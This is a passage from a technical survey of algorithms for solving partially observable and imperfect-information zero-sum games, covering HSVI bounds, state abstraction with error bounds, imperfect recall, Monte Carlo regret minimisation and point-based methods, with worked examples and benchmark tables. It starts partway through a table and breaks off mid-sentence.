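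| Game | States | Transitions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit, 3 × 3 grid | 143 | 2,671 | 4.5 seconds |
| Pursuit, 3 × 8 grid | 3,171 | 92,531 | Gap of 1.245 after 10 hours |
| Intrusion, two defenders | 964 | 9,633 | Within 640 seconds |
| Intrusion, three defenders | 4,656 | 121,239 | Within 560 seconds |

In the pursuit games, two pursuers hunt an evader they cannot see. The 3 × 7 grid took 10,267 seconds, nearly three hours. In the intrusion games, an attacker tries to cross two patrolled zones. Adding a third defender makes the game almost five times as large but slightly faster to solve, because a single defender in the first zone has a harder coordination problem. The number of states is therefore a poor predictor of running time.

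In the third kind of game, a patroller guards up to 17 targets. When an attack took three steps, HSVI solved even the largest instances in about 305 seconds. When it took four, HSVI reached the desired gap between the bounds in 70 per cent of the largest instances, and the others ended with an average gap of 3.77.

Solving the one-stage programs and discarding redundant planes and points typically took 85 per cent of the running time. In the pursuit games, computing the starting bounds to a tolerance of 0.025 instead of 1 made the whole run about ten times faster. These runs also used the fact that the pursuers know their own positions, so only the evader's position is uncertain.

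### Continuous states, constraints and no discount

The same lower and upper bounds work in several more general models. *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (2023) uses them for games with a continuous range of states, in which the less informed player perceives the environment through a neural network that sorts its inputs into finitely many classes. Each class corresponds to a region of the state space, and the method divides the space into finitely many polyhedra on which the model is constant. It then computes bounds over these polyhedra instead of over a finite list of states. The examples include a vehicle that must predict a pedestrian's movements.

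*Solving Partially Observable Stochastic Shortest-Path Games* removes the discount. The uninformed player incurs a cost at every step until the play reaches a target, and the algorithm solves a series of depth-limited versions of the game. Without a discount, later errors no longer shrink automatically, so the algorithm cannot use the growing tolerance ρ(t) to end a trial.

In September 2026, *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* applied HSVI to games in which the players may use only certain strategies. An SA-MDP is a decision problem in which an adversary alters what the decision maker observes. The method restricts each one-stage game to the feasible strategies and leaves the rest of HSVI unchanged, so the resulting strategies are feasible and still form an ε-Nash equilibrium. The paper uses γ = 0.999 for games with finitely many stages and warns that its worst-case bound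 becomes conservative when γ is close to 1. This effect can be large. In the original algorithm, raising γ from 0.95 to 0.999 makes the largest allowed D 2,500 times smaller if δ grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), as it does when the payoffs of each stage have a fixed range.

### Bounds when both players are informed

With private information on both sides, the bounds have to cover occupancy states instead of beliefs. A plane computed at one occupancy state holds only for others with the same conditional. Delage and colleagues extend it by adding a penalty for the distance. Let c̃ be the conditional at which they computed a plane, and let ν(h₁) be the plane's height for player 1's history h₁. At any occupancy state σ with marginal m₁, they use the upper bound

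Σ m₁(h₁)·ν(h₁) + Λ·‖σ − m₁c̃‖,

where ‖·‖ is the sum of absolute differences and m₁c̃ is the occupancy state with the right marginal and the stored conditional. They prove that V changes at a rate of at most

Λ = ½ × (stages left) × (largest stage payoff − smallest stage payoff).

The lower bound has the same form with the players exchanged.

The penalty can make a bound useless away from the point where it was computed. In the guessing game, suppose player 1 has type A with probability 3/4 and player 2 always has type B. Player 2's best guess is A, which limits player 1 to 0 with type A and 1 with type B, so the plane gives the exact value 1/4. At the occupancy state where each player's types are equally likely and the two types differ with probability 3/4, the plane has height 1/2 and the distance is 1. Each correct guess wins 1 from the opponent, so payoffs run from −1 to 1 and Λ is ½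 × 1 × 2 = 1. This makes the bound 3/2, although player 1 can never win more than 1. The value at that state is 0, because both players guess correctly with probability 3/4 and their expected winnings cancel.

A second difficulty is that maximising over one decision rule and minimising over the other with these bounds is not a convex problem. Delage and colleagues therefore also bound the value after player 1 chooses a decision rule d₁ but before player 2 replies. They store finitely many replies, each made up of a decision rule for player 2 and a strategy for the remaining stages. For a stored reply, every entry in the distance term is a multiple of some d₁(a₁|h₁), so that term is linear in d₁, like the rest of the bound. One linear program, with a constraint for each stored reply, then finds player 1's optimistic choice. Its dual gives a lottery over the stored replies, which player 2 can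 use in the original game without knowing the occupancy state.

The rest of the algorithm follows one-sided HSVI, including the proof that it stops, but the trials must cover a much larger space. In Competitive Tiger, a test game with two states, each player has four actions and three observations. After four stages, each player has 12⁴ = 20,736 possible histories, so an occupancy state needs a probability for each of about 430 million pairs of histories. The algorithm merges histories that are equivalent for predicting the rest of the game, but some games have few equivalent histories.

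The next table compares its results with those of the sequence-form linear program, with a time limit of one hour. Times show how long it took to reach a gap of 1 per cent of the largest conceivable range of total payoffs. Percentages show the gaps left at that limit.

| Game | Stages | Two-sided HSVI | Sequence form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive Tiger | 2 | 6 seconds | 1 second |
| Competitive Tiger | 4 | 4.8% | 14 minutes |
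| Competitive Tiger | 5 | 53.3% | No result |
| Recycling Robot | 4 | 4.9% | 13 seconds |
| Recycling Robot | 5 | 10.7% | No result |
| Matching pennies, unequal stakes | 6 | 8 minutes | 2 seconds |

The linear program outperforms HSVI on games small enough for it, as does CFR+, an iterative method, on the harder games. HSVI has the advantage of still returning bounds when the linear program returns nothing, though a gap of 53 per cent between them gives little information about the value. Part of this gap may be avoidable, because Delage and colleagues set Λ in the experiments to twice the constant they had proved sufficient. They name better constants and tighter starting bounds as the next improvements.

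Restricting the players' information avoids the distance penalty. In *Solving Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Public Observations*, Horák and Bosanský let both players have private information but require that each can reconstruct the other's belief. The value is then convex in player 1's belief and concave in player 2's. Their algorithm closely approximated the values of games with hundreds of states.

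### Virtual games and missing values

All these methods assume that the game has a value. Kartik and Nayyar's *Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* treats a general model in which the game may not have one. In that case, the most player 1 can guarantee (the lower value) is less than the least to which player 2 can hold player 1 (the upper value). With finitely many stages and actions, this can happen if a player forgets, because the theorem that the two values are equal assumes perfect recall.

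Their method divides what the players know into common information, which both have, and private information. It replaces each player with a virtual player who sees only the common information and chooses a decision rule for the real player. Both virtual players also see all the earlier decision rules, so both can compute π, the joint distribution of the hidden state and the private information given what is common. The dynamic program works backwards from the last stage:

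V⁻(π) = max over d₁, min over d₂ of [expected stage payoff + expected V⁻(π′)],

V⁺(π) = min over d₂, max over d₁ of [expected stage payoff + expected V⁺(π′)],

where π′ is the distribution at the next stage. At the start of the game the results satisfy

lower value ≤ V⁻ ≤ V⁺ ≤ upper value.

Suppose virtual player 1 copies a strategy from the original game and ignores the announced rules. An opponent who knows this strategy can already predict every rule from the common information, and so learns nothing new from the announcements. Player 1 therefore guarantees as much in the virtual game as in the original. The same argument for player 2 gives the last inequality.

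HSVI's computed bounds enclose the unknown value, whereas here the computed numbers, V⁻ and V⁺, lie between two unknown ones, the lower and upper values of the original game. If the original game has a value, all four quantities are equal and the dynamic program finds it exactly. Kartik and Nayyar prove that the game has a value when one player knows everything the other knows and also sees the state, and that the program then yields an optimal strategy for that player. If the game has no value, V⁻ is only an upper bound on what player 1 can guarantee, and V⁺ is only a lower bound on what player 2 can enforce.

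When a player forgets even one past choice, the payoff they can guarantee can be lower than the payoff their opponent can hold them to. Suppose player 1 secretly picks heads or tails, forgets the choice and picks again, while player 2 picks Left or Right at the second step. Player 1 gets 1 for two heads against Left or two tails against Right, and 0 otherwise. Because player 1 forgets the first pick, any randomness in the two picks is independent, so the best guarantee is 1/4, from tossing a fair coin each time. Player 2 cannot hold player 1 below 1/2, because against any known mixture of Left and Right, player 1 can plan two heads or two tails, whichever is more likely to win.

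In the virtual game, player 1 announces the probability x of heads at the first step. The second step is then a matrix game with x and 1 − x on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, whose value is x(1 − x). Player 1's best choice is x = 1/2, so V⁻ and V⁺ are both 1/4. The dynamic program gives V⁻ = V⁺ even though the original game has no value, so this equality does not prove that a value exists.

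## Shrinking the game by merging states

A belief grid with ten hidden states can need trillions of points, and bounds on the value also take longer to compute as the number of states grows. An alternative, called abstraction, is to solve a smaller game that resembles the original. Abstraction has three steps, each of which can go wrong.

1. **Merge.** Group states, signals or actions that look alike and treat each group as one. If the members of a group call for different play, no strategy in the smaller game suits them all.
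2. **Solve.** Find optimal strategies in the smaller game. If the merge makes a player forget something, the smaller game can be harder to solve than the original, or have no value.
3. **Map back.** In the original game, play every member of a group the way the solution plays the group. The opponent still sees the original game and can exploit differences that the merge erased.

Sandholm and Singh (2012), in *Lossy Stochastic Game Abstraction with Bounds*, show how the last step can fail. An attacker picks location A or B. The defender wins by guarding the location the attacker picks, loses by guarding the other, and draws by standing between them. A draw is the most the defender can guarantee. If the abstraction leaves the attacker only A, the defender's solution is to guard A, which loses in the original game when the attacker picks B. If the abstraction is made coarser by also removing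 the defender's option of guarding A, the solution improves to standing between the locations, which is optimal in the original game.

Such reversals can occur only when the abstraction also restricts the opponent. If the opponent can use every strategy in the full game, the player is maximising the true guarantee, and a finer abstraction only adds strategies to choose from. Refining the abstraction therefore never makes an optimal solution more exploitable.

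### Merging without loss

If two states in Aumann and Maschler's model have the same payoff matrix, merging them and adding their prior probabilities leaves the value unchanged. This is because player 1 can replace different plans for the two states with their weighted average, which earns the same payoff against anything player 2 does.

Gilpin and Sandholm automated such merges in 2007 with an algorithm called GameShrink. It applies to games like poker, where chance deals the signals and the players see each other's bets. Two signals are equivalent if the deals still possible after each, including the opponent's cards, can be paired one-to-one so that paired deals are equally likely and have the same payoffs for every sequence of bets. Before any public card appears, the ace of spades and the ace of hearts are equivalent, because swapping spades and hearts in every deal gives such a pairing.

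An equilibrium of the merged game is also an equilibrium of the original. If the opponent treats equivalent signals alike, a player faces the same decision problem after either one. A deviation that helped the player after one signal would also help after the other, so it would help in the merged game too, which is impossible at an equilibrium.

In Rhode Island Hold'em, a small poker game, each player has one private card and the players share two public cards. The game tree has 3.1 billion nodes, and the sequence-form linear program has about 91 million rows and 91 million columns. GameShrink reduced the rows and columns to about 1.2 million each, and Gilpin and Sandholm solved the game exactly. However, larger games are still too large to solve after lossless merging, as *Automated Construction of Bounded-Loss Imperfect-Recall Abstractions in Extensive-Form Games* (2018) recounts.

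### Reward error and transition error

Merging states that are similar but not equivalent introduces error. Sandholm and Singh gave the first algorithms that limit this error in general stochastic games. They measure two differences between the original game and the smaller one.

- The reward error ε_R is the largest difference between a payoff in the original game and the corresponding payoff in the smaller game.
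- The transition error ε_T compares the probabilities of moving to each group of states. For each group, take the largest difference between the two games over all current states and actions, then add these differences up.

Payoffs are non-negative. Let W_j be the largest value that any player has in the smaller game with j stages left. For a game of k stages, define

f_k = k·ε_R + ε_T·(W₁ + … + W_{k−1}).

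Sandholm and Singh prove that any strategies from the smaller game earn within f_k of their smaller-game payoff when played in the original game. If these strategies form an equilibrium from every state onwards, no player can gain more than 2k·f_k by deviating in the original game. Since W_j can grow in proportion to j, f_k grows like k² and the bound on the gain grows like k³.

The extra factor k is unnecessary. Suppose that with k − 1 stages left, the best deviation in the original game earns at most f_{k−1} more than the smaller game's equilibrium payoff. One stage earlier, every deviating action corresponds to an action in the smaller game, where it gains nothing. The mismatch between the games adds at most ε_R + ε_T·W_{k−1}, so the best deviation earns at most f_k more than the smaller game's equilibrium payoff. Following the equilibrium earns at most f_k less than that payoff, so deviating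 gains at most 2f_k.

For a one-stage example, take two visible states whose matrices are zero off the diagonal. The diagonal entries are 1 and 1 in the first state, and 1.2 and 0.8 in the second. Merging them into a matrix with diagonal 1.1 and 0.9 gives a reward error of 0.1. Player 1's optimal strategy in the merged game is to play Top with probability 0.45. This guarantees 0.45 in the first state, whose value is 0.5, and 0.44 in the second, whose value is 0.48. The losses of 0.05 and 0.04 are well below the bound of 0.2.

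The bound quickly becomes too weak to use as the number of stages grows. The next table assumes stage payoffs between 0 and 1, ε_R = 0.01 and ε_T = 0.02.

| Stages k | Largest possible total payoff | Published bound 2k·f_k | Bound without the extra k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| 20 | 20 | 160 | 8 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 50 |

For a discounted game, Sandholm and Singh suggest abstracting only the first L stages and playing arbitrarily afterwards. This adds at most γ^L/(1 − γ) times the range of stage payoffs to the possible gain. If γ = 0.9 and the range is 1, abstracting 44 stages keeps the addition below 0.1.

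Their two algorithms build the smaller game backwards from the last stage. The greedy one takes each action in a state and adds it to an existing group if its payoffs and transitions are close enough to those of the group's representative. It then groups the states in the same way, joining two only if their actions can be paired. The other algorithm solves an integer linear program for each stage to find the fewest representatives and divide the allowed error between states and actions.

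Finding the smallest abstraction is NP-complete even for one stage, one state and two players. Optimising all k stages together is even harder, because errors at one stage multiply transition probabilities at another. Sandholm and Singh note that the constraints become polynomials of degree k, so choosing the best abstraction again involves products of unknowns.

### Merging hidden states

Sandholm and Singh's strategies depend on the current state, so both players must see it, and their bound does not directly apply to games with a hidden state. Replacing the state with player 2's belief does not fix this, because the next belief depends on player 1's whole strategy as well as on the action played.

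A hidden state that never changes allows a simpler bound. Merge a group of states into one, and give it the average of their matrices, weighted by the prior. If player 1 then treats the group as a single state, the expected payoff in the original game equals the payoff in the merged game, whatever player 2 does. The merged game's value W is therefore an amount that player 1 can guarantee. If no entry differs by more than d between two matrices in the same group, replacing each matrix with the average changes the payoff of any pair of strategies by at most d per stage. The original value V therefore satisfies

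W ≤ V ≤ W + d.

The error per stage does not grow with the length of the game, because the state never changes and so no transition error accumulates.

For example, suppose Zamir's states A and B are each the average of two equally likely states whose entries differ by at most 0.4. With a grid of C = 100, merging each pair reduces the number of beliefs from 176,851 to 101. At equal priors, player 1 can still guarantee 1, and the true value is at most 1.4.

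The smaller problem remains non-convex. A belief in the merged game gives the probability of each group and keeps the proportions within a group at their prior values. These beliefs form a flat slice of the original belief space, and on that slice the value of the merged average game equals the original v. In this example, the slice still contains the M-shaped curve from Zamir's game, so a local search for a splitting can still get stuck. Merging A with B as well would remove the non-convexity by leaving only one belief, but player 1 could then gain nothing from signalling and would earn v(1/2) = 0 instead of 1.

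### Summarising the belief

*Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* keeps the states and shrinks the belief instead. Horák and colleagues replace player 2's belief b with a feature vector χ = Ab, where the matrix A has far fewer rows than the game has states.

Their test game takes place on a computer network with n machines. The attacker, player 1, spreads from the first machine towards a target. The defender, player 2, cannot see which machines are infected and places a decoy on one link at each stage. The state is the set of infected machines, so there are up to 2^(n−2) + 1 states. There are n features, one for each machine's probability of being infected.

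Several beliefs can have the same features. If two machines are each infected with probability 1/2, they may always be infected together or never together. Horák and colleagues let player 1 choose the most favourable belief that fits:

U(χ) = max over b with Ab = χ of [value of the stage game at b, with U as the value of future play].

The extra choice can only help player 1, so U(χ) is an upper bound on the true value at every belief with features χ. Each stage is still a linear program, and χ appears only on the right-hand side of its constraints. U is therefore concave in χ, for the same reason that the one-shot value is concave in the prior. This lets HSVI use χ in place of the belief.

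Two further steps keep the computation small. The linear program tracks only the probability of each attack path and its joint probability with each infected machine, so it doesn't have to list every set of infected machines. The possible feature vectors fill a cube with 2ⁿ corners, and the HSVI bound that is built from points would normally need a starting point at each one. Because infecting another machine never hurts the attacker, the bound can start from a single corner.

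With full beliefs, HSVI ran out of memory on half of the networks with 11 machines, which have at most 513 states. With the features, it used less than 1 GB on networks with 17 machines and up to 32,769 states. On small networks, full beliefs were sometimes faster. Horák and colleagues measured the loss from using the features on 100 random networks of each size from 5 to 10 machines, and the worst gap between the two methods' bounds was 1 per cent. The theory gives the direction of the error but does not limit its size, so the loss may not be as small for other networks or features.

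### Bounds for games with private information

Kroer and Sandholm (2014), in *Imperfect-Recall Abstractions with Bounds in Games*, bound the loss from merging situations that a player could originally tell apart in general games with private information. They match the possible endings of the game after the merged situations and measure the differences in payoffs, in the probabilities of later chance moves, and in how likely each underlying position is. The bound adds up these errors over the player's successive decisions, weighted by the probability of reaching each one. It therefore grows in proportion to the number of decisions on a path, whereas an earlier bound by Lanctot and colleagues grew with the number of situations in the whole game.

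Matched endings must share the other players' moves and the later moves of the player whose situations are merged. In a repeated game with one informed player, merging two of player 1's states after the same history satisfies this condition. Merging player 2's situation after Top with the one after Bottom generally does not, because player 1 chooses rows according to the state.

Kroer and Sandholm's later paper, *A Unified Framework for Extensive-Form Game Abstraction with Bounds* (2018), gives a zero-sum example of what can happen without such a condition. Chance deals one of four equally likely cards, which form two pairs, called red and black here. Player 1 sees the card and either stops the game or continues. If player 1 continues, player 2 learns only the card's color and then chooses Left or Right. With the players' roles swapped to fit this report's convention, player 1's payoffs are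 as follows, where ε is small and positive.

| Card | Pair | Stop | Continue, Left | Continue, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | ε | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | Red | −ε | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | Black | −ε | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | Black | ε | −1 | 1 |

Player 2's choices have the same payoffs in both pairs, so merging red and black creates no payoff error. In the merged game, player 2 tosses a coin, and player 1 stops on cards 1 and 4 and continues on 2 and 3. Player 1 earns ε/2. In the original game, player 2 can play Left on red and Right on black, which reduces player 1's payoff to (ε − 1)/2. The loss is 1/2 although the payoff error is zero. Player 1's decision to continue reveals the card to anyone who knows the colour, and the merged game leaves this out.

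The 2018 paper also gives an exact formula for the loss that requires no such condition, but the formula depends on the particular strategies, so it can be used only after solving the smaller game. It also proves the first bounds for approximate equilibria of the smaller game, which matter in practice because finding an exact equilibrium often takes too much computation.

### Forgetting as a source of non-convexity

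Some merges make players forget earlier information. In die-roll poker, each player rolls a private die in each of two rounds, and the higher total wins if nobody folds. By the second round, a player has seen one of 36 pairs of rolls. Kroer and Sandholm found that their error bound falls to zero with 11 groups. There are 11 possible totals, from 2 to 12, and only the total matters at this point, so a player loses nothing by forgetting the individual rolls.

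In other games, forgetting removes the convexity that perfect recall provides. Recall the player who secretly picks heads or tails, forgets the pick and then picks again. The sequence form normally has a separate variable for each pair of picks. After forgetting, the player must use the same probabilities at the second step whatever the first pick was, so the joint probabilities must satisfy

z(a, b) = x(a)·y(b).

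The same product requirement made player 1's long-run signalling problem non-convex, with the hidden state in place of the first pick. Here it rules out choosing two heads or two tails with equal probability, which would guarantee 1/2 instead of 1/4.

Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo proved in 1992 that solving two-player zero-sum games with imperfect recall is NP-hard. The problem is hard even with one player. Suppose chance picks a clause from a 3-SAT formula and asks the player for the values of its three variables, one at a time. The player wins if these values make the clause true. At each step, the player remembers only the name of the current variable, and must therefore give each variable the same value, or the same random mixture of values, in every clause. The player can win for certain only if the formula is satisfiable. With perfect recall the game would be trivial, since the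 player could make each clause true separately.

How hard a game is to solve depends on what players forget. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) converts some games into an equivalent form with A-loss recall, where players lose information only by forgetting their own past actions. One-player games of this form can be solved in polynomial time, because a player who follows a fixed plan can work out the forgotten actions from it. No plan lets a player recover a forgotten clause that was dealt by chance.

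Kroer and Sandholm avoid the hard problem in two ways. The merges they allow exclude the kind of game in Koller and Megiddo's proof, and their guarantee requires only that the player could gain little by switching actions in each merged situation, not that the strategies form an equilibrium of the merged game. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), an iterative method that repeatedly shifts play towards actions that would have done better, can find such strategies. In a version of die-roll poker with four-sided dice and correlated rolls, the total amount the two players could gain by changing their strategies in the original game fell to about 0.25 under the strongest correlation, compared with 1 for always folding.

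The strongest poker programs use merges outside these conditions. They discard all earlier signals so that they can describe the present in more detail, and *KrwEmd* (2025) reports better play when they keep some of this history. Without a useful bound in advance, researchers test the resulting strategies. *Abstraction Agent* (2026) maps the strategies back to the full game and computes an exact best response to them, which measures how exploitable they are. The full game must be small enough to compute a best response, though this is much easier than finding an equilibrium. *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (2025) applies the same test to abstractions learned by a neural network. With enough groups, the abstraction closely reproduced the structure of the card game Goofspiel. In Oshi-Zumo, a bidding game, solving the whole learned game sometimes gave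 worse strategies than looking only a few moves ahead.

### Limited memory and rounded beliefs

In games without a last stage, histories grow forever, so players' memory must be limited even if there are few states. Sang and Maheshwari (2026), in *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games*, let players use only the last ℓ pieces of public and private information. They prove that an equilibrium of the resulting finite game is an ε-Nash equilibrium of the original discounted game. As ℓ grows, ε goes to zero if old observations gradually lose their influence on beliefs.

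Their proof assumes that the belief based on public information does not depend on the players' strategies. This excludes signalling through actions, because what an action reveals depends on the player's strategy.

Chatterjee, Lurie and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating the Uniform Value in Hidden Stochastic Games with Doeblin Condition*, round beliefs instead. Neither player in their games sees the state, but both see all actions and the same signals, so they share one belief about the state, which they can compute without knowing each other's strategies. Rounding this belief to finitely many values gives an ordinary stochastic game with visible states, and algorithms exist for its long-run value.

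This value approximates that of the original game if the original satisfies a Doeblin condition. Roughly, for every way of playing, there must be a fixed belief that the players have some chance of coming close to after enough stages, whatever belief they started from. The condition guarantees that a uniform value exists, so Ziliotto's game, whose value keeps oscillating, cannot satisfy it. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that no algorithm can compute the value exactly, even when the condition holds.

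A hidden state that never changes also fails the condition. Players who start out certain of state A and players who start out certain of state B all stay certain, so their beliefs never get closer.

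## Sampling beliefs and play

Sampling keeps the original game but calculates with only part of it, whereas abstraction solves a smaller game instead. An algorithm can sample the game tree, playing out some of the possible histories to estimate how much each action earns. It can also sample the space of beliefs, or of occupancy states when both players have private information, by computing the value at selected points and using the results everywhere else. The random errors from sampling play average out over many draws, while the errors from sampling beliefs come from the gaps between the selected points.

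### Estimating the payoff matrix

In the sequence form, a finite game is the problem

max over x, min over y of xAy,

where x and y give the probabilities of each player's action sequences, and A gives the payoff for each pair of sequences, weighted by the probabilities of chance's moves. The problem is convex but can be huge. *Solving Large Sequential Games with the Excessive Gap Technique* (2018) recounts that linear programming fell out of favour for such games because the program often does not fit in memory. Even when it fits, each step of the solver takes too long. Newer methods start from arbitrary strategies and improve them little by little.

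Many of these methods use gradients. Player 1's gradient is the vector Ay, which lists the payoff of each of player 1's sequences against y. Player 2's gradient is xA. Computing these products takes most of the running time, so in 2010 Gilpin and Sandholm proposed replacing A with a sparser matrix Ã, built by random sampling, and solving the sampled game.

If xAy and xÃy differ by at most δ for every pair of strategies, then a strategy within ε of optimal in the sampled game is within ε + 2δ of optimal in the original. This is because the game's value and the payoff the strategy guarantees each differ by at most δ between the two games.

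Suppose the sample consists of m independent draws of chance's moves, such as deals of cards. Let Δ be the range of payoffs and N the number of pairs of deterministic plans. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, with probability at least 1 − η

δ ≤ Δ·√(ln(2N/η) / 2m).

If each player has 1,000 binary decisions, N is 2²⁰⁰⁰, and about seven million draws keep δ to at most 1 per cent of the payoff range with 99 per cent probability. Halving δ takes four times as many draws. Running the gradient method for longer on the same sample does not reduce δ.

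### Monte Carlo regret minimisation

Drawing a new sample at every iteration removes this fixed error. Marc Lanctot and colleagues did this in 2009 with Monte Carlo counterfactual regret minimisation, a sampled version of CFR.

CFR keeps a running total for each action in each situation a player can recognise. The action's regret is how much more it would have earned there than the player's current mixture of actions. At every iteration, CFR adds this regret to the total, weighted by the probability that chance and the opponent lead play to that situation. The player then chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals.

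These local totals bound the player's overall regret, which is how much more the best fixed strategy would have earned over all T iterations. If the two players' overall regrets divided by T are r₁ and r₂, the guarantees of their average strategies differ by exactly r₁ + r₂. The value lies between the two guarantees, so neither strategy's exploitability exceeds that sum. For CFR, the sum shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T.

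A full iteration of CFR goes through the whole game tree. External sampling, a Monte Carlo version of CFR, samples chance's moves and the opponent's actions at random but tries all of the player's own actions. If two players alternate for 20 moves in total, with two choices at each move, a full iteration reaches about a million endings, while a sampled one reaches 1,024. The course notes *15-888 Computational Game Solving* (2021) present external sampling as an unbiased estimator of the vector Ay, so its average over all possible samples is exactly Ay.

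In the first two-column game, played once with equal priors against a player 2 who mixes the columns equally, the true vector has 1/4 for Top in state A, 1/4 for Bottom in state B and 0 elsewhere. A sample of state A and Left gives an estimate of 1 for Top in A, and a sample of state B and Right gives 1 for Bottom in B. The other two possible samples give only zeros. Each of the four samples has probability 1/4, so the estimates average to the true vector.

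Outcome sampling also samples the player's own actions, so it follows a single path through the tree. It must correct for the probability of the action it draws. If it draws Top in state A with probability 0.1, it multiplies the resulting payoff by 10. The estimate is still unbiased but varies much more.

*Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games* (Farina, Kroer and Sandholm, 2020) shows that any regret-minimising algorithm can use any unbiased estimator of the gradient. Monte Carlo CFR is a special case, and the paper gives a stronger guarantee for it than the original one.

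The algorithm controls its regret on the estimated payoffs. Against any fixed strategy, the difference between this regret and the true regret is a sum of T random terms, each with mean zero given the past. If M and M̃ bound the ranges of the true and estimated payoffs, then with probability at least 1 − p the true regret exceeds the estimated one by at most

(M + M̃)·√(2T·ln(1/p)).

Dividing by T gives an error of order 1/√T. In the original guarantee of Lanctot and colleagues, the error has a term that grows like 1/√p, where p is the failure probability. Reducing p from one in a hundred to one in a million multiplies that term by 100, compared with only 1.7 with the logarithm.

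Exploitability depends on the best strategy in hindsight, which depends on the samples. Replacing 1/p in the formula with the number of a player's deterministic plans divided by p makes the formula cover all of those plans at once. With a payoff range of 1, external sampling, ten binary decisions and a million iterations, sampling then adds at most about 0.01 to the average regret with 99 per cent certainty. M̃ can be far larger for outcome sampling because it divides by small probabilities.

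Tree sampling makes each iteration cheaper, but the algorithm still stores a total for every history and action it may have to play.

### Adding points

Belief sampling instead relies on the fact that many histories can lead to similar problems for the rest of the game. In 2003, Pineau, Gordon and Thrun developed point-based value iteration (PBVI) for one-player problems with a hidden state. In 2025, Escudie and colleagues extended PBVI to games in which both players have private information, using their equilibrium-preserving reduction to occupancy states.

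Their algorithm stores finitely many of the sets Γ from the earlier formula for the value, each belonging to one strategy of player 1. It estimates the value at any occupancy state as the best guarantee among those strategies. The algorithm runs in rounds, each with two phases.

1. **Improve.** Working back from the last stage, solve a linear program at each stored occupancy state and add the resulting set Γ.
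2. **Expand.** Working forward from the start, simulate one stage from the stored points and add some of the results as new points.

The algorithm chooses new points by comparing player 2's conditionals, which here also include the hidden state. From each stored conditional, it computes successors for different decision rules of player 1 and actions of player 2. It keeps the successors far from the points it already has, measuring distance as the sum of absolute differences in probability. Each expansion at most doubles the number of stored conditionals.

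### The linear program at a point

At an occupancy state σ, player 1 has to choose a decision rule for the current stage and one of the stored strategies for the rest of the game. Let θ_Γ(h₁, a₁) be the probability that, after history h₁, player 1 plays a₁ and then follows the strategy behind Γ. The program is

maximise Σ_{h₂} f(h₂), subject to

f(h₂) ≤ Σ_Γ Σ_{z₂} u_Γ(h₂, a₂, z₂) for every h₂ and a₂,

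u_Γ(h₂, a₂, z₂) ≤ Σ_{h₁,a₁} θ_Γ(h₁, a₁)·g_α(h₁, h₂, a₁, a₂, z₂) for every Γ, every α in Γ, and every h₂, a₂ and z₂,

Σ_Γ Σ_{a₁} θ_Γ(h₁, a₁) = 1 for every h₁, with all θ_Γ(h₁, a₁) ≥ 0.

Here g_α is the expected payoff from the case where player 2 plays a₂, observes z₂ and then replies as in α. It includes the probabilities from σ and an equal share of the stage payoff for each observation, so summing over observations counts that payoff once. The first constraint lets player 2 choose the worst action for player 1 after each history, and the second lets player 2 choose the worst reply after each observation.

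Escudie and colleagues obtain θ by multiplying two unknowns, a lottery over the stored sets and a decision rule. The program does not need to constrain θ to this product form, because player 1 is allowed to use private information, including h₁ and a₁, to choose the continuation. The product requirement that made the long-run signalling problem non-convex therefore does not arise.

Using a separate variable for each observation keeps the program small. With 100 stored replies and three observations, a version that lists every way of assigning a reply to each observation would need a million combinations. The program above needs only 300 constraints for each Γ, h₂ and a₂.

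The solution defines a new strategy for player 1 and therefore a new set Γ. Adding this set cannot lower the estimated value, because the estimate is a maximum over the stored sets. The algorithm extracts a complete strategy by solving these programs forward from the start. The dual of each program gives a worst-case reply by player 2, which determines the next occupancy state.

### Density and exploitability

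Let δ now be the greatest distance from any reachable conditional to the nearest sampled one, and let m be the largest absolute stage payoff. For a game of N stages with discount factor γ, Escudie and colleagues bound the exploitability of player 1's strategy by

4mδ/(1 − γ)² · [1 + Nγ^(N+1) − (N + 1)γ^N].

Half of this bound covers the error in the estimated value, and the other half covers the loss from turning that estimate into a strategy. As N grows, the bound approaches twice the corresponding error bound for one-player problems.

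The benchmarks have no discounting (γ = 1), so the same argument gives 2mδN(N + 1), or 220δ for ten stages with payoffs between −1 and 1. Guaranteeing an exploitability of 0.02 would require every reachable conditional to lie within about 0.0001 of a sample. This is infeasible in spaces with thousands of dimensions, so the low exploitability in the experiments must have another explanation, such as good play reaching only a small part of the space.

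Sampling the conditionals densely is also not enough by itself. In the guessing game with p = 1/2, player 2's conditional is the same whatever the probability q that player 2 has type A. An update at q = 0.7 stores the strategy of always guessing A, which guarantees q − 1/2. At q = 0.1 this guarantee is −0.4, while the true value is 0.4, even though the single sampled conditional is exactly right for every q. The proof avoids the problem by assuming that the algorithm has also updated the value at the nearby occupancy states built from the sampled conditionals.

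Pruning weakens the guarantee further. One kind discards every set Γ that is not the best at any stored point, and another discards points whose values the remaining sets already approximate well. Escudie and colleagues write that they can control the error from each kind separately, but that the errors may compound when both are used, and the formal guarantee may then be lost. They accept this risk because pruning saves so much time. On a five-stage game, the pruned versions reached a similar exploitability in a fraction of the unpruned version's time.

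A sample can be unreliable in the harder pursuit games, where payoffs go as low as −100 per stage. On a 2 × 2 grid with four stages, the unpruned version's strategy had an exploitability of 37. The strategies from the two pruned versions had exploitabilities of 48 and 1.

### Two half-steps

The program at each point grows with every stored set, because it has a separate copy of player 1's decision rule for each Γ. The two-step method of Escudie et al. (ICML 2026) avoids these copies.

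The calculation runs backwards, so it begins with player 2's half-step. The algorithm takes an intermediate occupancy state, in which player 1's decision rule is already fixed, and solves the program above with player 1 choosing only the lottery over continuations. It then stores the resulting set of hyperplanes α(s, h₁, a₁), one for each history and action of player 2. Each hyperplane describes what player 1 gets in each state s, after each history h₁ and for each action a₁.

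Player 1's half-step then reuses the stored hyperplanes. For each stored set Γ, it solves

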